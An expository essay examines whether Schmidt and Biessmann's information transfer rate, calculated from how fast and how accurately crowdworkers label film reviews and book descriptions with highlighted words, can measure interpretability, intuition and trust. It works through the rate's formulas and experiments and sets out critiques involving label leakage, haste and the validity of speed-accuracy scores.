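# Whether one objective interpretability score can capture understanding, intuition and trust

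## What an interpretability score could measure

Machine-learning models label text, score loan applications and flag medical scans, but people can rarely tell from the output alone why a model gave it. An interpretability method produces information about why. An explanation is what the method shows a person, such as a few highlighted words or a sentence. Researchers have built many such methods without agreeing on how to tell a good one from a bad one. One proposal is to give each method a single score based on what people do when they see its explanations.

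The number comes from an experiment with film reviews. In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) trained a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to decide whether a review is positive or negative. They then asked paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to label reviews the same way, and timed each answer. Some workers saw only the text. Others saw the text with three words highlighted in yellow, which an interpretability method had picked out as driving the classifier's decision. The workers did not see the decision itself.

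Those three yellow words might benefit a worker in several ways. They might help her predict the classifier's output, answer faster, or feel that she sees why the classifier decided as it did. She might also come to trust the classifier, or simply go along with it. Schmidt and Biessmann want one quantity, the information transfer rate, to measure the quality of the highlights, and they derive a measure of trust from it. Whether that can work depends on how strongly these possible benefits are correlated.

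### Understanding

For the purposes of measurement, a person understands a model when she can say or predict what it does. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives a definition for each ability. It defines interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, and also as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. Prediction is much easier to test, because it can be checked against the model's actual output.

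Researchers call such a test a simulation test. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran it in two forms with 32 trained undergraduates. In forward simulation, people study examples and then predict the model's output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict the output after the input is changed. One example used the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the classifier had labelled positive. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, gave "funny" and "moment" positive weight and "sucks" negative weight. The altered review replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". Three of six responses correctly predicted that the label would stay positive before people saw explanations from LIME or a second method, and five of six did so afterwards.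 Six responses are too few to prove much, but the example illustrates the task.

Someone who passes a simulation test may still lack understanding. In their 2023 paper on explainable AI (XAI), *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues separate "knowing that", which people can put into words, from "knowing how", which shows in what they can do. Their example is English grammar: native speakers choose correctly between the simple present and the present progressive, so they would all pass a simulation test, but many could not explain the choice. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) explicitly argues that a person can observe and replicate a process without understanding what lies beneath it.

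*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) recounts that in the 1690s someone asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, and that he calculated the right answer but gave a faulty explanation for it. His explanation would have produced wrong answers on slight variants of the problem, but checking only his original answer would not have revealed this. This is a reason to prefer tests with altered inputs, which may expose a faulty account of the model.

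*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) still finds no settled definition of understanding, and adopts an account on which a person understands something if she has one or more of the relevant abilities. On that account, prediction is part of understanding, so a simulation test measures part of it but leaves out the ability to say why.

### Two senses of intuition

Schmidt and Biessmann want their score to capture intuitive understanding, and they propose that "faster and more accurate decisions" indicate it. Intuition in this behavioural sense means answering quickly and correctly, without effort. People also use the word for the feeling that one sees why, and an explanation can produce either one without the other.

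The behavioural sense has a long history in psychology. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, describe intuition as fast, effortless and based on experience, a state of "knowing without knowing why". Their example is a statue that dealers offered to the J. Paul Getty Museum as ancient Greek. Experts tested it for a year and judged it authentic. A former curator of the Metropolitan Museum glanced at it and felt that something was wrong, but could not say why. Nobody has since settled the statue's age, so the curator's feeling cannot be checked. Because speed alone does not show expertise, *Intuition in chess* lists making correct decisions more often than chance among five marks of expert intuition.

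These accounts tie intuition to practice. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* quotes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's definition of intuition as a feeling that rests on long experience, appears quickly and has an unconscious rationale. A Mechanical Turk worker has read plenty of film reviews but has no experience with the classifier, so her quick, correct answer may reflect what she knows about reviews rather than any understanding of the model. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by including equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, so that nobody could do well by guessing the true label.

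The feeling of seeing why is closer to what Zander and colleagues call an aha-experience, which is sudden understanding that arrives with ease, pleasure and confidence in its truth. That confidence is a poor guide to whether the understanding is correct. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Ten cents immediately comes to mind as the price of the ball, but the correct answer is five cents. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Thompson and colleagues on problems that prompt this kind of error. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt. Faster answers felt more right, even though the intuitive answers were all wrong.

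People's feeling of understanding also shrinks when they have to apply it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and can openers, then had them write out step by step how some of the devices work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. The same can happen with explanations of AI models. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment in which people's felt understanding consistently fell once the researchers asked them to apply it.

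### Trust and reliance

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Studies have used the word "trust" for both. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, counted how often they went along with the machine's prediction, and called the percentage trust. They found that explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm handled university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that the explanation interface left it unchanged. These results may not contradict each other, since the first team measured behaviour and the second measured an attitude.

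Attitude and behaviour influence each other only weakly. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether someone follows advice, so a tired worker may go along with the highlighted words while thinking poorly of the classifier.

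A hospital or a court needs appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Counting how often people agree with the model doesn't measure this, because the count would also rise if highlights led them to accept wrong advice.

### Objective and subjective measures

Researchers compute an objective measure from what people or programs do, such as correct answers or response times, and a subjective measure from what people say about their own state, usually in a questionnaire. An objective score can still measure the wrong thing, because "objective" describes only where the data come from. Subjective measures are more direct for trust as an attitude and for the feeling of seeing why, since nobody has better access to either than the person who has it. Behaviour is better evidence for reliance, prediction and quick correct answers.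 According to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), researchers mostly use self-reports to measure trust.

A score is also distinct from the thing it stands for. Psychologists call an unobservable feature of a person, such as an ability or an attitude, a construct, and they call a measure valid to the degree that it measures what its users say it does. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers with only questionnaires may wrongly conclude that people will rely on a system, while researchers with only behavioural data may wrongly conclude that people trust it.

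Objective scores of understanding have their own validity problem. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) points out that an observer can predict a model's output simply because the explanation restates it, which raises accuracy without teaching the observer anything about how the model works. Highlighting three words of a review in yellow can also leak the answer, since a worker who sees "fun" among them can click "positive" without reading the rest. To avoid leakage, Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test items in their forward test. Schmidt and Biessmann's workers saw the highlights on the same review they were judging, so a gain in their speed or accuracy could come from understanding, leakage or both.

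### One word for several aims

The concern that interpretability covers too many things for one score predates the score. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept". People ask for interpretable models in order to trust them, to find causes in data, to know whether a model will hold up in new conditions, to inform a human decision or to check for discrimination. According to Lipton, these requests arise when a model's formal objective, usually accuracy on test data, misses something people care about. For example, one model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that care away.

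Trust alone has several meanings in Lipton's analysis. It can mean confidence that a model is accurate, feeling at ease with it, or willingness to hand over control, which depends on whether the model errs in cases a person would have got right. Lipton concluded that any claim about interpretability should start from a specific definition.

Schmidt and Biessmann cite Lipton but draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that because nobody agrees on a definition of interpretability, the field should agree on a measurement, just as Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence instead of defining it. Without a common measure, researchers cannot compare methods across studies, and developers have no target for improving them. But researchers could all adopt the same score and still disagree about which of Lipton's aims it serves.

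Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, approached the problem from the side of evidence and sorted evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real tasks with people, for instance doctors who diagnose patients with the help of explanations.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks with people, often laypeople. Simulation tests belong here, and so do experiments in which people pick the better of two explanations.
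- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It scores a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for the quality of explanations.

They thought the level without people was most appropriate for kinds of model that human experiments had already validated. The film-review experiment belongs to the middle level, and tests in the courts and hospitals that Schmidt and Biessmann have in mind would belong to the first.

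Researchers adopted the scheme, but not exactly as its designers described it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, reports that researchers rarely evaluate on real tasks because doing so takes time and the results are specific to one application. The survey also describes functionally-grounded evaluation as a check on how accurately an explanation reflects the model. This check is useful, but it doesn't substitute for human judges, because an explanation can reflect a model perfectly and still confuse everyone who reads it.

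### Three tests for a substitute

Much of this field relies on substitute measures. Researchers run a simulation test with laypeople instead of studying doctors at work, measure response time instead of intuition, or replace the laypeople with a program. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked that results on a substitute reflect performance in real settings. Three tests check this by comparing a substitute with the measure it replaces, so a substitute that passes all three is still only as valid as that measure.

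**A substitute should rank methods in the same order as the measure it replaces.** One possible substitute for the simulation test is to ask people how good the explanations are. Hase and Bansal collected both kinds of data on five methods, with ratings from 1 to 7. On tables of personal data, LIME had the highest rating (5.36) and the largest gain in prediction accuracy (11.25 percentage points), but a composite of several methods had the second-highest rating (5.10) and the smallest gain (0.33 points). On film reviews, LIME again had the highest rating but only the fourth-largest gain (0.99 points). The gains have margins of error of roughly nine to thirteen points, so their order is uncertain. Still, a developer who chose by ratings would have had little assurance of choosing the method that helped most.

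**The score should change when the measure it replaces changes.** A score can rank five methods correctly but stay flat when one of them improves, which makes it useless for tracking progress. Hase and Bansal examined this using individual responses. On film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. That range is consistent with a modest link or none.

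**The score should keep doing both once people tune methods to raise it.** Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that after someone formalizes a proxy, an optimization problem remains, and optimizing a score can raise it without improving what it is supposed to measure. Lipton's example is the credit score, which is supposed to reflect how likely a person is to repay a loan. Borrowers can raise it by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't change their ability to repay. Lipton also warned that developers who optimize explanations to satisfy subjective demands may end up with misleading but plausible ones. Objective scores have the same problem. A highlighter tuned only to help readers guess a classifier's verdict on a review could learn to mark the most cheerful or gloomy words, whether or not the classifier had used them. Agreement between two measures on methods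 that predate the score cannot rule this out, so the evidence has to come from methods deliberately tuned to score well.

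## Calculating the information transfer rate

There are many interpretability methods for explaining a model's outputs, and Schmidt and Biessmann found little in the existing comparisons to guide the choice between them. Some researchers had scored methods on computing time, or on how a model's output changed when they disturbed the parts of the input that a method ranked highest. Neither directly measures human understanding. Others had compared explanations only qualitatively. A common score, like the Turing test that Schmidt and Biessmann take as their precedent, gives people evidence to argue over only if they agree to use it.

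They build the score on three propositions:

1. The quality of an interpretability method should not depend on the task or on the model.
2. The quality of a method should capture intuitive understanding.
3. Faster and more accurate decisions indicate intuitive understanding.

Schmidt and Biessmann aim for a measure that doesn't depend on the task, but they grant that some tasks and models are easier to interpret than others, so they hold both constant whenever they compare methods. They treat fast, accurate answers as a sign of intuitive understanding, which lets them measure this vague quality by recording answers and response times on a web page. Their 2019 experiments assume this link and do not test it.

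### From answers to bits

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 film reviews positive and 50 negative. Someone who has not seen the reviews has one bit of uncertainty about the classifier's label for any one of them, as with a fair coin toss. Learning a worker's label for that review removes the whole bit if the worker always agrees with the classifier, and none of it if the worker answers at random.

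To calculate it, one counts how often each combination of a worker's answer *h* and a model's output *m* occurs, and compares this with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

$$I(H;M)=\sum_{h,m} p(h,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(h,m)}{p(h)\,p(m)}$$

Suppose the worker agrees with the classifier on 40 of the 50 positive reviews and 40 of the 50 negative ones. Each kind of agreement then makes up 0.40 of all cases and each kind of disagreement 0.10. If the worker's answers were unrelated to the classifier's, all four proportions would be 0.25. The agreements contribute 2 × 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.25) = 0.54 bits and the disagreements 2 × 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.25) = −0.26 bits. The total is 0.28 bits, so 80% agreement transfers much less than 0.8 bits. At 90% agreement the total is 0.53 bits, so going from 80% to 90% adds almost as much as going from 50% to 80%.

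The information transfer rate (ITR) divides this quantity by the average response time *t*:

$$\mathrm{ITR}=\frac{I(H;M)}{t}$$

A worker who agrees with the classifier 80% of the time and needs seven seconds per review has a rate of 0.04 bits per second. If she halves her time without losing accuracy, the rate doubles.

A participant's answers carry information about the classifier even when she sees no explanation. She can tell that a review is hostile, and a good classifier usually labels hostile reviews negative. A raw rate would therefore mostly reflect how easy the texts are and how good the classifier is. Schmidt and Biessmann measure the rate with plain text and again with highlights, on the same task and model, and use the increase to measure the quality of the explanation method.

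### The 2019 experiments

Schmidt and Biessmann ran the experiment on two tasks. In the first, workers read a book's product description and assigned the book to one of nine categories. The descriptions came from a proprietary collection of 744,463 books, and about 6,100 of them went into the test. The second was the film-review task, which used 1,024 IMDb reviews, with 128 for each rating from one to four stars (counted as negative) and from seven to ten stars (counted as positive).

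The classifier was a deliberately simple logistic regression on word counts. It represents a text by how often each word occurs, discounts words that are common across texts, and ignores word order. For each category, it multiplies each word's value by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sums into probabilities. It correctly classified about 87% of the film reviews and 86% of the books that were not used in training.

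Two interpretability methods each picked three words per text to highlight. For each text, LIME makes 2,500 copies with random words missing, runs the classifier on every copy, and fits a small linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the remaining words. The words with the largest coefficients matter most to the output for that text.

For each word, COVAR calculates how closely the word's value varies with the classifier's prediction of a given category across the whole test set. Within a text, it multiplies each word's score for the predicted category by the word's value there and highlights the three words with the highest results. Reading the classifier's learned weights directly is misleading when words tend to occur together, since the classifier may put most of the weight on one word and little on the other. COVAR, on the other hand, can highlight a word that the classifier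 hardly uses if that word tends to occur with words that it does use. COVAR is much faster than LIME, taking 0.014 seconds per text on a laptop compared with 0.75 seconds.

Nine different workers labelled each text. The researchers randomly assigned each annotation to one of three conditions: plain text, LIME highlights or COVAR highlights. The text appeared and the timer started only when the worker clicked a button. The researchers did not tell the workers that a classifier was involved. They discarded texts in which repeated words would have brought the number of highlighted words above three. This gave about 9,200 answers for the film reviews, or roughly 3,000 per condition. In a separate experiment on the book task, the researchers highlighted random words to check whether yellow highlighting helps regardless of which words it covers.

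| Task and condition | Correct answers | Average time | ITR against model predictions (bit/s) | ITR against true labels (bit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, plain text | 61.7% | 8.67 s | 0.156 | 0.165 |
| Books, LIME | 64.5% | 8.10 s | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| Books, COVAR | 65.9% | 8.12 s | 0.189 | 0.197 |
| IMDb, plain text | 78.0% | 8.91 s | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| IMDb, LIME | 81.7% | 7.18 s | 0.045 | 0.047 |
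| IMDb, COVAR | 84.5% | 6.66 s | 0.072 | 0.060 |

COVAR produced the highest information transfer rate on both tasks. Measured against the model's predictions, it raised the rate by 21% for books and by 260% for film reviews. Random highlights lowered the rate for books by 4.5%, so the benefit depends on which words are marked. The gains in accuracy and speed were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but Schmidt and Biessmann give no margins of error for the rates, so COVAR's small lead over LIME on books is hard to judge. Despite the average gains, LIME highlights slightly lowered accuracy in one of the nine book categories, and in another, workers took over a second longer with COVAR than with plain text.

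Multiplying each rate by its average time gives the bits per answer. For film reviews, these rose from 0.18 with plain text to 0.48 with COVAR, a factor of 2.7, while workers answered 1.3 times as fast. Most of the 260% gain therefore comes from workers agreeing with the classifier more often, and the rest from answering faster. The gain still depends heavily on the task, since the same method produced both 21% and 260%. A developer can use these numbers to compare COVAR with LIME on film reviews, but not to give COVAR a standalone score.

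### Checking the figures by hand

A reader can roughly reproduce the published film-review rates against true labels from the accuracies and times alone. If the two labels are equally common and people err equally often in both directions, mutual information depends only on the share *p* of correct answers. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces*, which has nothing to do with interpretability but needs the same quantity to compare images pixel by pixel, gives the formula:

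$$I=p\log_2(2p)+(1-p)\log_2[2(1-p)]$$

With plain text, *p* is 0.780. The first term is 0.50 and the second is −0.26, so each answer carries about 0.24 bits, and dividing by 8.91 seconds gives 0.027 bits per second. With COVAR, *p* is 0.845. The terms are 0.64 and −0.26, which add up to 0.38 bits, and dividing by 6.66 seconds gives 0.057 bits per second. The published rates are 0.028 for plain text and 0.060 for COVAR.

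The small gap comes from the assumption about errors. Workers with COVAR highlights correctly labelled 92.4% of the positive reviews but only 76.8% of the negative ones. Because they seldom called a positive review negative, the answer "negative" was right about 91% of the time and was more informative than an average answer. Using both accuracies in the full formula gives the published values of 0.40 bits and 0.060 bits per second. The same correction for plain text gives 0.25 bits and 0.028 bits per second.

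The rates against the model's predictions are harder to check, because Schmidt and Biessmann do not report how often workers agreed with the classifier. However, the simple formula can be solved for agreement. A rate of 0.020 bits per second with plain text corresponds to about 74% agreement, and 0.072 with COVAR highlights to about 88%. Workers would thus have agreed with the classifier less often than with the true labels when they saw plain text (74% against 78%), and more often when they saw COVAR highlights (88% against 84.5%). The trust coefficient, which divides one rate by the other, is meant to detect this kind of shift.

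### Earlier measures of speed and accuracy

Psychologists have related choice times to information since the early 1950s, when W. E. Hick studied how reaction time grows with the number of alternatives. Researchers on brain-computer interfaces later needed a similar measure for devices that let people with severe paralysis pick letters or symbols using brain signals. Designers can usually make these devices more accurate by making them slower, so comparing two devices on accuracy alone favours the slower one.

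*Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* (Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins, 2013) reviewed 72 articles on communication devices controlled by brain signals and found 12 different combinations of performance measures. More than half of the articles (38) reported only accuracy. Thompson and colleagues recommended mutual information or the information transfer rate as the standard measure for the part of a device that turns brain signals into selections, because they thought incompatible measures were slowing the field's progress. Schmidt and Biessmann made much the same complaint about interpretability six years later.

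The usual version of the rate in that field is the Wolpaw formula. It takes the most that a choice among *N* equally likely options can carry, log₂ *N*, subtracts what errors cost, and divides by the time per selection *T*. With *P* for the accuracy and *E* = 1 − *P* for the share of errors:

$$\mathrm{ITR}=\frac{\log_2 N-h-E\log_2(N-1)}{T},\qquad h=-(P\log_2 P+E\log_2 E)$$

The Wolpaw formula needs only one accuracy figure because it assumes that every option is equally easy to get right and that errors spread evenly over the others. With two options, it reduces to the hand calculation above. The assumptions fail badly on the book task. Workers with plain text labelled 87% of the books correctly in the easiest category and 40% in the hardest, and they probably confused similar categories more than dissimilar ones. The formula gives 0.122 bits per second for these workers, about a quarter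 below the published 0.165.

Schmidt and Biessmann do not cite this literature. They credit two studies of models built from rules, trees or tables, in which Huysmans and colleagues (2011) and Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) measured how fast and how accurately people could reproduce a model's decisions. Schmidt and Biessmann added the step of combining the two measurements into one. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) and its successor, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), instead treated response time, accuracy and satisfaction as separate results. In the 2018 experiments, more complex explanations consistently made people slower and less satisfied but had much less effect on accuracy. This supports including time, since a score based only on accuracy would have missed most of the difference.

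Rates of 0.02 to 0.2 bits per second are far below the figure of about 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister (2024) give for human behaviour in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. The difference comes mainly from what the rate counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses typing as an example: pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. A worker on the film-review task reads up to a thousand characters, but only her choice between two labels counts. She would have to answer perfectly ten times a second to reach 10 bits per second. The rate measures how quickly people produce a particular answer and leaves out most of what they take in while reading.

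### Later uses

Most researchers who test explanations on people do not measure solution time, which the rate requires. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed experiments on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to a model. It found that 77.9% of the studies measured accuracy, 13.2% measured agreement with the AI and 14.7% measured solution time, so at most about one in seven could have reported a rate.

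Researchers have adopted the idea behind the rate more widely than the formula. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, adopted the link between intuitive understanding and fast, accurate decisions but reported accuracy and reaction time separately. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, lists the 2019 work among measures of trust that people show through their actions.

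Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), whose team included both of the rate's designers, did calculate it in *More Than Words*. They asked whether highlighting whole sentences helps readers more than highlighting single words. The classifier was BERT, a neural language model. The highlights came from SHAP, which scores a word or sentence by how much the model's output changes, on average, when that word or sentence is added to various subsets of the rest of the text. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Toloka each labelled 50 texts, either film reviews or Wikipedia articles whose tone was promotional or neutral. The highlights covered a tenth of each text.

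On film reviews, the results contradicted those of 2019. Workers with plain text were right 87% of the time and had a rate of 0.009. Word highlights lowered accuracy to 80% and the rate to 0.005, while sentence highlights lowered accuracy to 84% and left the rate at 0.009. On Wikipedia articles, the rate was 0.0014 with plain text, 0.0007 with word highlights and 0.0018 with sentence highlights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights help on hard tasks and hinder on easy ones. Haste may also matter, because three highlighted words can help a reader who skims more than one who reads the whole review. The Toloka workers spent about 42 seconds on a film review, while the Mechanical Turk workers with plain text in 2019 spent 9 seconds.

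The evidence on sentences is thin, however. Dividing the number of annotations by 50 gives only 12 to 15 people in each condition. On Wikipedia articles, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and the spread in rates between people was about as large as the average rate. Zafar and colleagues reported accuracy and time alongside the rate, and wrote that "no single human-in-the-loop metric" covers every relevant aspect of an explanation's quality.

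### Choices left to the evaluator

Two teams could apply the same definition of the rate to the same answers and publish different numbers. The biggest decision is which labels to compare people's answers with. Schmidt and Biessmann use the model's predictions to measure interpretability and the true labels to measure productivity. For COVAR on film reviews, the gain is 260% measured against the model's predictions and 113% measured against the true labels. Zafar and colleagues used only true labels, because their classifiers were right so often that the two sets of labels nearly coincided, and because they argued that in practice people mostly use explanations to help them reach the correct answer. Using true labels makes sense for judging an assistant, but when a model errs often, the resulting rate can rise while people learn nothing about the model.

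An evaluator must make several decisions about how to measure time. In the 2018 experiments on complexity, for example, the comparison included only the response times of people who had answered correctly, and each person's average was subtracted first so that slow readers did not distort the results. In one example, Thompson and colleagues included the pauses between selections. The texts also affect response times. In *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023), people took longer over longer texts and tended to answer faster when the classifier was more confident. If an evaluator gives one method shorter or clearer texts than another, the measured times will reflect the difference between the texts.

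The result also depends on whether the rate is calculated for everyone together or for each person separately. Suppose one worker is always right and takes ten seconds, and another guesses at random in two. Their individual rates are 0.1 and 0 bits per second, which average 0.05. Pooled together, they are right 75% of the time in an average of six seconds, which gives a rate of 0.03. The 2019 figures match a pooled calculation, whereas Zafar and colleagues calculated a rate for each person, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

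The number of classes limits how much information an answer can carry. The maximum is one bit with two equally common labels and 3.17 bits with nine, which largely explains why the book rates are several times higher than the film-review rates even though workers got fewer books right. The maximum is lower when the classes are uneven. If 90% of the texts share one of two labels, even a perfect answer carries only 0.47 bits on average.

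Mutual information is overestimated when there are few answers, because random guesses rarely look perfectly unrelated to the labels. On 50 texts with two labels, a person who guesses will appear to convey about 0.014 bits per answer on average. Toloka workers with plain text spent 46 seconds on a Wikipedia article. At that pace, guessing would appear to convey 0.0003 bits per second, a sizeable part of published rates between 0.0007 and 0.0018. More classes make the problem worse, since nine categories give 81 combinations of answer and label to estimate, compared with four for two categories. Brain-computer spellers are an extreme case, typically with 36 options and about 30 selections per test. Thompson and colleagues advise using the Wolpaw formula when data are that scarce, and full mutual information when there are enough answers to show that accuracy differs between options.

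Zafar and colleagues used scikit-learn's *mutual_info_score*, which returns its result in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm and equal to 1.44 bits. They label their rates as bits per second and mention no conversion. If they made none, every rate they published is about 30% too low. Their ranking of words and sentences would stay the same, but their numbers would be in different units from those from 2019.

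## Testing whether the rate measures understanding and intuition

Schmidt and Biessmann asked their workers to label each text correctly, not to predict the output of a classifier they did not know about. The information transfer rate therefore measures how often and how quickly workers agreed with the classifier while trying to label the texts correctly. A worker may agree with the classifier because the highlights taught her something about it, or only because she and the classifier both labeled the review correctly.

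A reader who labelled every film review correctly would do well on this score even if she knew nothing about the classifier. The classifier is right about 87% of the time, so she would agree with it 87% of the time and score 0.44 bits per answer. The real workers scored 0.18 bits with plain text and 0.48 bits with COVAR highlights. Better judgement of the reviews could account for much of that increase, but probably not all of it. The workers with COVAR highlights mislabelled 15.5% of the reviews and still scored slightly higher than the perfect reader would, so they seem to have shared some of the classifier's mistakes. The highlights conveyed something specific to the classifier, but it is harder to say whether that amounts to understanding.

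### Highlights that give the answer away

COVAR chooses its three words based on the classifier's predicted label, so what workers see already depends on the output they are supposed to match. Random highlights lowered the rate on the book task, but this control can't separate understanding from leakage, because random words neither explain the classifier nor reveal its output. A better control would show some workers only the three words. If they agreed with the classifier almost as often as workers who also saw the review, leakage alone could explain most of the gain.

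Highlights can even reveal the label in ways unrelated to the words' meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied models in which one part selects words from a text and another predicts the label from them. They trained a separate program to guess the model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDb reviews, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for one model and 54% for another, compared with 50% by chance. The paper calls these Trojan explanations. A person who noticed the pattern could match the model's output more often without learning anything about why a review counts as positive.

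Evaluators can't simply throw out explanations that leak, since most good ones do. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Its solution is to check, for each case, whether an observer can name the output from the explanation alone. This splits the cases into leaking and non-leaking ones. Within each group, the evaluator calculates Δ, the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation minus her accuracy with the input alone, and then averages the two groups with equal weight:

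$$\mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}}+\Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 10 lower it by 5 points. The plain average gain is 31 points, but the adjusted score is 15. Nobody can make this adjustment to the 2019 results, because no worker saw only the highlighted words.

### Opposite answers and hasty answers

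Even without leakage, the formula has two properties that fit badly with understanding. The first is that mutual information ignores the direction of the relation between two sets of answers. If a worker always gives the opposite of the classifier's label, and both labels are equally common, each of the two combinations that occur makes up 0.50 of all cases, compared with 0.25 if the answers were unrelated. The mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.25) = 1 bit, which is the maximum score and the same as for a worker who always agrees.

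An engineer would accept this result because she can flip back a signal she knows is inverted, but a person who is always wrong about what a model will do can't correct her predictions unless she knows they are always wrong. In 2019, people agreed with the classifier well above chance on average, so this didn't affect the published comparison. It becomes a problem on difficult material, where people can do worse than chance. Reporting the percentage of agreement next to the rate would fix this problem.

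Dividing by time causes more trouble, because it can favour a hasty person over a careful one. Workers with COVAR highlights were right 84.5% of the time and took 6.66 seconds per review, which gives 0.057 bits per second under the simple two-label formula. Someone who takes 15 seconds and is right 95% of the time scores 0.048, despite making about a third as many mistakes. She would have to finish in about 12.6 seconds to match the workers. Someone who glances at each review for one second and is right 65% of the time scores 0.066, higher than both.

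This preference could make sense if an employer could combine several quick answers into one good answer, but a simple majority vote doesn't achieve that here. If three hasty workers label the same review and make their errors independently, their majority answer is right 93.5% of the time and takes 20 seconds of labour in total. The careful worker is right more often and takes 15 seconds. The rate describes what an ideal code could achieve over many uses of a noisy channel, and people labelling reviews have no such code.

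Psychologists have run into similar difficulties with their own combined scores. The inverse efficiency score, which *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* traces to Townsend and Ashby, divides the average time of correct answers by the share of correct answers. An average of 900 milliseconds at 90% accuracy gives a score of 1,000 milliseconds, and lower scores are better. If the careful worker speeds up to 10 seconds and stays at 95%, she now has the better information transfer rate (0.071 against 0.057), but the hasty worker still has the better inverse efficiency score (7.9 seconds against 10.5). The two formulas penalize errors differently, and the data can't show which penalty is right for measuring understanding.

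Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, examined how the inverse efficiency score became popular and found that the works cited in its support never endorsed its general use. They also found that recent validation studies show it serves none of its main purposes well. These findings don't apply directly to the information transfer rate, which penalizes errors more heavily, but they do suggest that a plausible formula for combining speed and accuracy needs its own validation, which Schmidt and Biessmann did not attempt.

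### Speed as a sign of intuition

The assumption that fast, accurate answers indicate intuitive understanding has a basis in psychology. According to *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), many psychologists distinguish processes that a stimulus triggers automatically from deliberate ones that use working memory. Some argue that the option people choose faster is the intuitive one.

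Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, object that people also answer faster when the options are easier to tell apart. In two sets of choice data, they found no evidence that either type of choice was systematically faster once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option. They could also make a well-known difference in speed appear or disappear by varying the options. In the 2019 experiment, random assignment gave each condition texts of similar difficulty, which avoided one form of this problem. But highlights would make the two labels easier to tell apart whether they conveyed understanding or just the answer.

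*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* also relays the point that the quicker of two conditions may still be slow enough for deliberate thought. Workers with COVAR highlights took 6.66 seconds, which is plenty of time to think but too little to read a whole review. The shortest film reviews had 400 characters, or roughly 70 words, so workers would have had to read about ten words a second to finish one, more than twice an ordinary reading pace. Workers with plain text took 8.91 seconds and would have needed to read about eight words a second. Most people in both conditions must have been skimming, and the highlights may have helped mainly by showing them where to look.

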